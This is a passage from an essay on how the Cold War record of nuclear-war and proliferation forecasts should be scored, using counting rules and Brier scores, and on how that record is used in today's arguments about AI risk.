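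Mueller thinks neither side had a motive for a major war. In his view, the victors of 1945 were content with what they had, remembered the war too well to want another, and knew that any direct fight could escalate. Soviet ideology favored revolution and subversion over an all-out attack. He thinks nuclear weapons added little because the prospect of another conventional world war was already enough to deter both sides. Stalin had seen the United States supply his army with more than 400,000 trucks while fighting on two fronts itself, so he had reason to fear American industry even without the bomb.

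One objection is that memories of the First World War did not prevent the second. Mueller replies that Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States would not have started that war, and that after 1945 the countries that had wanted more territory could no longer start one. He also cites a war game that Schelling ran for American officials in 1961, in which the players calmed every crisis he invented. The Soviet archives contain no known plan for an unprovoked attack, which is stronger evidence than any game. Mueller is probably right that the risk of deliberate war was much lower than most pessimists thought.

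It is harder to tell how much nuclear deterrence contributed to that. If leaders had no wish to attack, deterrence made little difference, but fear of nuclear weapons may be why they had no wish to attack. Mueller points out that countries fought nuclear powers in Korea, Vietnam and the Falklands, so nuclear weapons do not deter every war. Those wars did not threaten the survival of a nuclear power, though, and the two superpowers never fought each other openly. He concedes that nuclear weapons may be useful insurance against another Hitler.

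Neither explanation covers a leader who believes that missiles are on their way. Baum and colleagues note that keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which is meant to deter an attack, also makes an accidental launch more likely. Mueller answers that three Harvard analysts in the 1980s found it hard to invent a plausible path to a major war even when they allowed for accidents. This is somewhat reassuring, but planners had also failed to foresee that a training tape could set off an alert.

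Preventive action affects both terms, and it includes the taboo that Schelling credits with much of the peace. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, and Schelling reads this as a sign that leaders had come to see the unbroken record as worth protecting. He also points to the vast sums that both sides spent on conventional forces in Europe, which only made sense if they hoped to keep a war there from going nuclear. If he is right, each peaceful year made the next a little safer, and assuming a constant annual risk overstates the danger today.

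Technical measures are easier to assess. Barrett and colleagues calculate that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk in their model would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The experts in the 2024 survey thought that six policies together, including a crisis communications network and reviews of each state's safeguards, would halve the risk of a catastrophe, but they gave the network only a 15% chance of being set up. These estimates concern future measures, but they make it plausible that the improvements of the 1960s and later reduced the risk somewhat.

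Each of these explanations leaves some risk, so the world also needed luck. How much it needed depends on the size of that risk. The chance of a nuclear war by now would have been about 8% at an annual risk of 0.1%, 56% at 1%, and 98% at 5%. People who say that only a miracle prevented nuclear war are therefore assuming a high annual risk, which is hard to believe after 81 years without one. If the risk was nearer 1%, avoiding nuclear war took about as much luck as calling a coin toss correctly.

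## How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

Most people judge the Cold War pessimists by half a dozen alarming quotations from famous people and the remark that none of it happened, rather than by likelihood ratios. The quotations are usually genuine, but someone else choosing from the same decades could give the forecasters a very different record.

### Who gets quoted

Mueller compiled one of the fullest lists, quoting Grew, Einstein, Snow, Kahn, Kennedy, Morgenthau, Schell and McPhee's unnamed scientist as part of his case against nuclear alarm. The psychologist Steven Pinker printed a shorter list in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress. Pinker's list also includes Einstein, Kahn, Snow and Morgenthau, so it adds little new evidence, but a reader who sees Snow quoted in both books may conclude that forecasts like his were very common.

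Pinker's most damaging example is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who told students in 1976 that he was completely certain they would all be dead by 2000. His forecast had a date and no conditions or hedges, so a scorer can only mark it as failed.

Émile Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, argued in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that Pinker took at least two quotations in the first quarter of the chapter completely out of context. The biologist Jerry Coyne replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, that Torres had offered no substantive criticism of Pinker's data on progress. Even if Pinker fairly represented the people he quoted, a list of accurate quotations can give a false picture of what forecasters in general expected.

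Yusuf set out to survey the forecasts rather than argue against them, so he includes ones that were right and ones that were too optimistic. He notes, for example, that American estimates of Soviet medium-range missiles stayed too low throughout the Cold War, which a list of false alarms would omit. But he relied on declassified American documents and writing in English, so Soviet and Chinese forecasters are missing. He also writes more about arsenals and the spread of the bomb than about the chance of war.

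### The calmer forecasters

Yusuf's survey includes the American scholar Michael Mandelbaum, who predicted in 1983 that the nuclear future would be like the past. He wrote that nuclear weapons would continue to exist, but that the two most heavily armed countries would not use them because they would go on deterring each other. That same year, 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. Mandelbaum's prediction has held for more than forty years.

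Mandelbaum's forecast is as open-ended as Morgenthau's. A single war could refute it however long peace has lasted, so a scorer who leaves Morgenthau's forecast undecided should leave Mandelbaum's undecided too. Mandelbaum also wrongly expected the superpowers' arms race to last into the twenty-first century, when it was over within a decade.

Robert Johnson, a State Department official, is an even better example of a forecaster the quotation lists miss. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that China would dominate Southeast Asia as soon as it had the bomb. Johnson wrote in internal reports that a Chinese bomb would not change the real power relations among the major states. He thought China was "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless it was seriously attacked, and he expected it to avoid rash military action. His forecasts were right, but he wrote them for other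 officials, so they had no chance of becoming famous.

Mueller does mention Johnson, along with the political scientist Richard Rosecrance, who argued in 1964 that the spread of nuclear weapons would not necessarily upset the international system. He also quotes his own 1967 suggestion that the problem of new nuclear states "may have already approached a finite solution". This was closer to the truth than Beaton's forecast of 32 nuclear states, but too hopeful, since India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea later built bombs.

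Mueller says that alarmists drowned out such voices, and he quotes the political scientist Richard Betts's explanation: "those interested in the question were those inclined to be worried about it." People who thought that nothing much would happen had little reason to write an article saying so. Mueller's own figures support Betts. The *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines, listed an average of 71 items a year on nuclear weapons and disarmament between 1972 and 1978, and 665 in 1983. A compiler who drew from these articles at random would therefore tend to pick more from 1983, when fear was high, than from those seven calmer years combined, without meaning to favor either period.

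### The forecaster's dilemma

Statisticians have studied the problems with judging forecasts on only some outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) observe in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public usually examines forecasts only after a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, admirers credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeals. If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, then "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and honest forecasters will look worse than those who exaggerate.

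Lerch and colleagues compared forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2. The best possible forecaster had an average squared error of 0.67. An "extremist", who took the best forecast and always added 2.5, had an error of 6.96. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was 1.61 and the best forecaster's was 2.12, so a judge who looked only at those outcomes would have preferred the extremist.

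The same thing can happen with forecasts of war. Imagine 100 crises. The true chance of war is 5% in 80 of them and 30% in the other 20. Ten end in war, four from the safer group and six from the more dangerous one. Dora knows the true chances and states them. Ernest always says 90%, and Frank always says 0%. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All 100 crises | The 10 that ended in war | The 90 that ended peacefully |
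|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, who states the true chances | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Ernest, who always says 90% | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Frank, who always says 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Dora is the best forecaster, but a judge who looks only at the wars will choose Ernest, and one who looks only at the peaceful crises will choose Frank.

People who score Cold War forecasts of nuclear war have only peaceful outcomes to judge them by, so they will always rank Frank first. Compilers who quote only the Ernests add another bias, because readers never learn that there were Doras.

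Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted before looking at what happened. Dora gave 20 crises a 30% chance of war, and six of them, exactly 30%, ended in war. Only ten of the 100 crises that Ernest rated at 90% did. In Tichy's supermarket example, if an item sells nothing on a given day, the forecast for it was bound to be too high, because sales forecasts are never negative. Similarly, every forecast that gave war any chance looks too high after a peaceful decade, even if the forecast was perfect.

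Tichy's advice also helps separate fair lists from unfair ones. A list of everyone who was certain of nuclear war is fair if it is complete and the compiler uses it only to judge people who were certain. It is unfair if the compiler presents it as a sample of all forecasters, most of whom may have been more like the RAND panel. Some gloomy forecasts about proliferation came true, so a compiler who keeps only the failures will leave out the 1966 intelligence estimate that singled out India.

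### Twelve forecasts

The next table puts twelve forecasts from earlier sections in a common form. They show how counting rules work and are not a sample of Cold War opinion. Nine are on Mueller's lists, so the set has the bias described above, and percentages calculated from it do not apply to forecasters in general.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Condition or exception | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
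| Grew, 1945 | War between the United States and the Soviet Union | None | None | "As certain as anything" |
| Einstein, 1945 | War, which most readers take to mean nuclear war | None | Powerful sovereign states remain | "Inevitable" |
| Russell, 1950 (reprinted 1951) | Extinction, barbarism or world government | End of the century | Nothing "quite unforeseeable" occurs | Sure of the three together, but not of any one |
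| Snow, 1960 | Some nuclear bombs go off | 1970 | No test agreement and a faster arms race | "Certainty" |
| Kahn, 1960 | A cataclysm | 2000 | No "more serious and sober thought" | "Firm belief" |
| Kennedy, 1960 | 10 to 20 nations with a nuclear capacity | End of 1964 | None | "Indications" |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 nuclear powers, then 15 or 20 | 1970 and 1975 | "Unless we are successful" | "May" |
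| RAND panel, 1964 | Another major war | 1974 and 1989 | None | 10% and 20% |
| Beaton, 1966 | 8 new nuclear states, then 16 more | 1985 and 1995 | Arms control might change the course | Presented as possible |
| McPhee's scientist, 1974 | A deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years | None, but a stated rate | None | An "expectation" |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | A strategic nuclear war | None | None | "Ineluctably" |
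| Schell, 1982 | Extinction or the abolition of nuclear weapons | "Soon" | None | Trusted that it would be abolition |

A scorer can apply four counting rules to this set. The loosest counts every gloomy statement and marks it as failed if the event has not happened by December 2026, whatever the wording. A second, stricter rule counts only dated forecasts. A third narrows these to forecasts that were unconditional or whose condition was met. The fourth counts only forecasts that gave a numerical probability.

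Every forecast eligible under any of these rules failed, at least on the readings explained below, so each number in the next table is both the number eligible and the number that failed. The columns on the right divide the totals by subject.

| Counting rule | Eligible and failed | War or explosions | Extinction | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gloomy statement | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Dated forecasts | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
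| Dated forecasts with the condition met | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The failure rate is 100% under every rule, but almost any collection of gloomy forecasts about nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons would fail, because there has been no nuclear war and the weapons have spread slowly. The rules differ in how many forecasters they count as failures, and which ones. Under the loosest rule, the failures include Morgenthau, who was sure of war and thought nothing could prevent it. The rule about numerical probabilities excludes him, and the only failure left is the RAND panel, which had expected peace.

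### Where the scorer has to choose

Several of these counts depend on judgment. Grew wrote before Hiroshima, so a scorer could leave him out. Einstein's forecast came true in Korea if any war is enough to fulfill it. With both changes, eleven forecasts are eligible under the loosest rule, and ten of them failed.

The number of dated forecasts could rise from seven to nine. McPhee's scientist gave a rate, which a scorer can test almost as easily as a deadline. The war Grew forecast became impossible when the Soviet Union dissolved, and that date could serve as his deadline.

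The hardest part of choosing which forecasts to count is deciding whether their conditions were met. Four are counted as having met them: Russell's, Kennedy's from 1960, the RAND panel's and Beaton's. Russell's counts because peace between rival states was not "quite unforeseeable", and Beaton's because his remark about arms control reads more like a caveat than a condition. The 1963 test ban rules out Snow's forecast and Kennedy's second one. Kahn's is left out because nobody can say whether his condition was met.

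Two honest scorers could apply the same rule to the same twelve forecasts and count seven failures or one, depending on how they decide these questions. A severe scorer could decide them all against the forecasters and count all seven dated forecasts as failures. A lenient scorer could decide them all in the forecasters' favor, which would remove Russell and Beaton and leave only Kennedy in 1960 and the RAND panel. If the lenient scorer also took Kennedy's "capacity" to mean that a country could build a bomb within ten years, Kennedy was right, and the RAND panel's forecast, the most careful of the twelve, would be the only failure.

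The rule about numerical probabilities is similarly incomplete. If "certainty" counts as 100%, Snow and Grew are eligible, and each gets a Brier score of 1 for a failed forecast. McPhee's scientist gave a rate of one explosion every five years, which implies about an 86% chance of at least one in ten years. None occurred, so the score is 0.75. The RAND panel's ten-year forecast also counts as a failure, although its score is only 0.01.

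Dividing the forecasts by subject exposes other weaknesses. The extinction column has two entries, from Russell and Schell, but neither flatly predicted that everyone would die, so a scorer who requires such a prediction would find none in the set. The seven forecasts about war or explosions overlap, since one nuclear war could have fulfilled most of them. On proliferation, a simple count of failures gives Beaton no credit for naming South Africa.

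The choice of forecasters matters as much as the scoring rule. Including Weizenbaum would add a failure to the first three rows of the table, and no dispute about conditions could remove it. A compiler could also replace Kahn's sentence about a cataclysm with another that Mueller quotes, in which Kahn predicted in 1970 that Japan would "unequivocally" start acquiring nuclear weapons by 1980. Japan did not, and the word "unequivocally" leaves little room for dispute. A compiler who wanted to defend Kahn could instead use his calmer remarks from 1965.

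### The case for each rule

The argument for counting every gloomy statement is that the public heard them all. When a famous scientist called war inevitable, few listeners noticed that he had given no date. The rule also prevents speakers from frightening an audience and later using their vague wording as an excuse. It is a reasonable way to measure the mood of a period but a poor way to measure anyone's judgment, because it scores people who said war might come as if they had said it would, and so counts even Schell as having wrongly predicted extinction.

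Counting only dated forecasts solves part of that problem but rewards forecasters for being vague about timing. Snow named a year and has been a standard example of error ever since. Morgenthau was just as sure but named no year, so the rule excludes his forecast. If forecasters knew that critics would use this rule, the cautious ones would stop giving dates.

It is only fair to judge forecasters on what they said, including any conditions they attached. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die young is not wrong if the patient quits and lives. Chivian (2018), a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, argued in reply to Pinker that people who do not recognize a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it. On this view, some of the forecasts counted as failures were warnings that helped prevent what they predicted.

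The defense that warnings helped prevent nuclear war is weakest for the forecasters who demanded the most. Snow asked for an agreement on nuclear tests and got a partial one, and Kennedy asked for a test ban and signed one. Einstein wanted a world government, and Schell wanted nuclear weapons abolished. Neither happened, and there was still no nuclear war. Their warnings may have made leaders more careful, but they were wrong if they thought only their remedies could prevent war.

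Counting only forecasts with numerical probabilities allows the fairest scoring, because the scorer does not have to guess how sure the forecaster was. But this rule keeps only one of the twelve forecasts, the RAND panel's. People who agree to give a number may also be more careful than people who make speeches, so a record built only from numerical forecasts would probably make the period's forecasters look better than they were. Judging Cold War opinion by the RAND panel alone would be as odd as judging it by Morgenthau alone.

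The only real disadvantage of dividing the forecasts by subject is that it leaves fewer in each group. Without that division, the poor record on proliferation can make the forecasts of war look worse than they were. Kennedy's estimates of how many countries would have nuclear weapons were far too high, but that error is not evidence about whether a war over Cuba was likely.

The best rule for choosing forecasts depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the public received exaggerated warnings should count nearly every forecast. Someone who wants to know which forecasters had good judgment needs forecasts with dates and probabilities. A list of forecasts is the wrong evidence for how dangerous the Cold War was. Much of the disagreement comes from people using a rule suited to one of these questions to answer another.

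### Fixing the rule before looking at the outcomes

Scorers could avoid many of these disputes by choosing the rule first. Lerch and colleagues recommend that whoever asks for a forecast should state in advance how they will score it. Nobody did this during the Cold War, and scorers today already know that nuclear war did not happen. They can still write down the rule before reading the sources, then apply it to every statement they find, including the inconvenient ones.

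Such a rule should first specify the sources of the forecasts. A compiler might take the same number of articles from each year of a few named journals and count every forecast in them, so that 1983 does not outweigh the whole of the 1970s. Intelligence estimates are even better, because the agencies wrote them regularly whether or not they were alarmed. The rule should then define the events, give a range of probabilities for words such as "likely", and specify what would show that a forecast's condition was met.

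Undated forecasts need a default deadline, and the result depends on which one the scorer chooses. With a 25-year deadline, the forecasts of Grew, Einstein, McPhee's scientist, Morgenthau and Schell have all failed. With a 100-year deadline, all except Grew's are still undecided. Neither deadline is obviously right, but a scorer who picks one before reading the forecasts at least cannot choose it to help or hurt a particular forecaster.

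Because everyone knows how the Cold War ended, it also helps to imagine other outcomes. Suppose one of the hydrogen bombs that fell at Palomares in 1966 had exploded. Hardly anyone would have said that a treaty signed in 1963 had voided Snow's forecast. People would have called him a prophet, and a scorer who would have given him credit then should count the forecast as a failure now. If a world war had broken out in 1970, critics would have called the RAND panel complacent for its 10% estimate, and a scorer who would have agreed with them should give the panel some credit now.

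This test does not settle every case. Schell's forecast, for example, could have come true in opposite ways, either if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1990 or if governments had abolished their arsenals that year. But the test does show when a scorer judges hits and misses by different standards, which is probably the most common fault in arguments about this record.

### The same record in arguments about AI

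Since 2023, both sides of the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence have cited the nuclear record. Critics of the warnings are usually loose about which forecasts they count. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor writes that "nuclear war was supposed to kill everyone" and places this fear in a series with overpopulation, pollution and global warming. He says the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse when it hasn't happened after about twenty or thirty years.

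Landau-Taylor is counting what large numbers of people believed, so he does not need to name a forecaster, a date or a probability. His evidence supports the claim that popular fear is a poor guide to when a disaster will come, but it is weaker evidence about expert forecasts, since very few experts predicted that nuclear war was certain to happen and to kill everyone. He acknowledges that the most careful writers speak only of possible scenarios, and so "are never publicly proven wrong", but he thinks they share the blame when they lend their authority to cruder versions of those scenarios. He also accepts that each prediction should be examined separately on its technical merits.

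The investor Sarah Guo made a broader version of the argument at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, saying that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Nuclear weapons are a much better comparison for AI than trains are, because leading scientists feared a catastrophe and the weapons could cause one. The comparison is also more awkward for the critics, because if the nuclear danger was real, a long list of failed forecasts is compatible with a real danger from AI.

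Pinker comes close to conceding this. In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear that AI will destroy humanity to the panic over the Y2K bug, a programming fault that some people expected to crash the world's computers on January 1, 2000. Yet he calls nuclear war a real threat that is "nowhere near being solved". He therefore treats the quoted forecasts as evidence against the forecasters, not against the danger. That rule is defensible, but it prevents him from using the failed nuclear forecasts to dismiss the AI danger, so he has to rely on his arguments about how people would design and test AI systems.

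People who are worried about AI tend to ignore the failed forecasts and treat nuclear war as an unrealized risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, a chapter published the same year, Beard and Bronson write that nuclear weapons and disruptive technologies continue to threaten human survival and that the world may be in more danger than ever. Neither text gives a deadline. If only dated forecasts count, such claims can never be scored as wrong, so the lack of failures is not evidence that they are right.

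The same side also argues that eighty years without nuclear war show that governments can cooperate against a shared danger. This treats the old forecasts as conditional and assumes that cooperation kept them from coming true. That may be correct, but the argument needs evidence that particular agreements prevented a war. Mueller would answer that the superpowers never wanted to fight one.

Forecasters of AI can still agree on a counting rule before anyone knows the outcome, which is no longer possible for the Cold War. Landau-Taylor cites *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Its title refers to the year they then thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Their median estimates were later, from 2028 to 2032. A critic who calls the forecast failed in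 January 2028 will be judging it by its title rather than by those estimates. A defender could then object that nobody ever defined general intelligence, an excuse that was available from the start. To prevent this, the two could write down now what would count as general intelligence, who will decide whether it has arrived, and what probability each of them gives it for each year.
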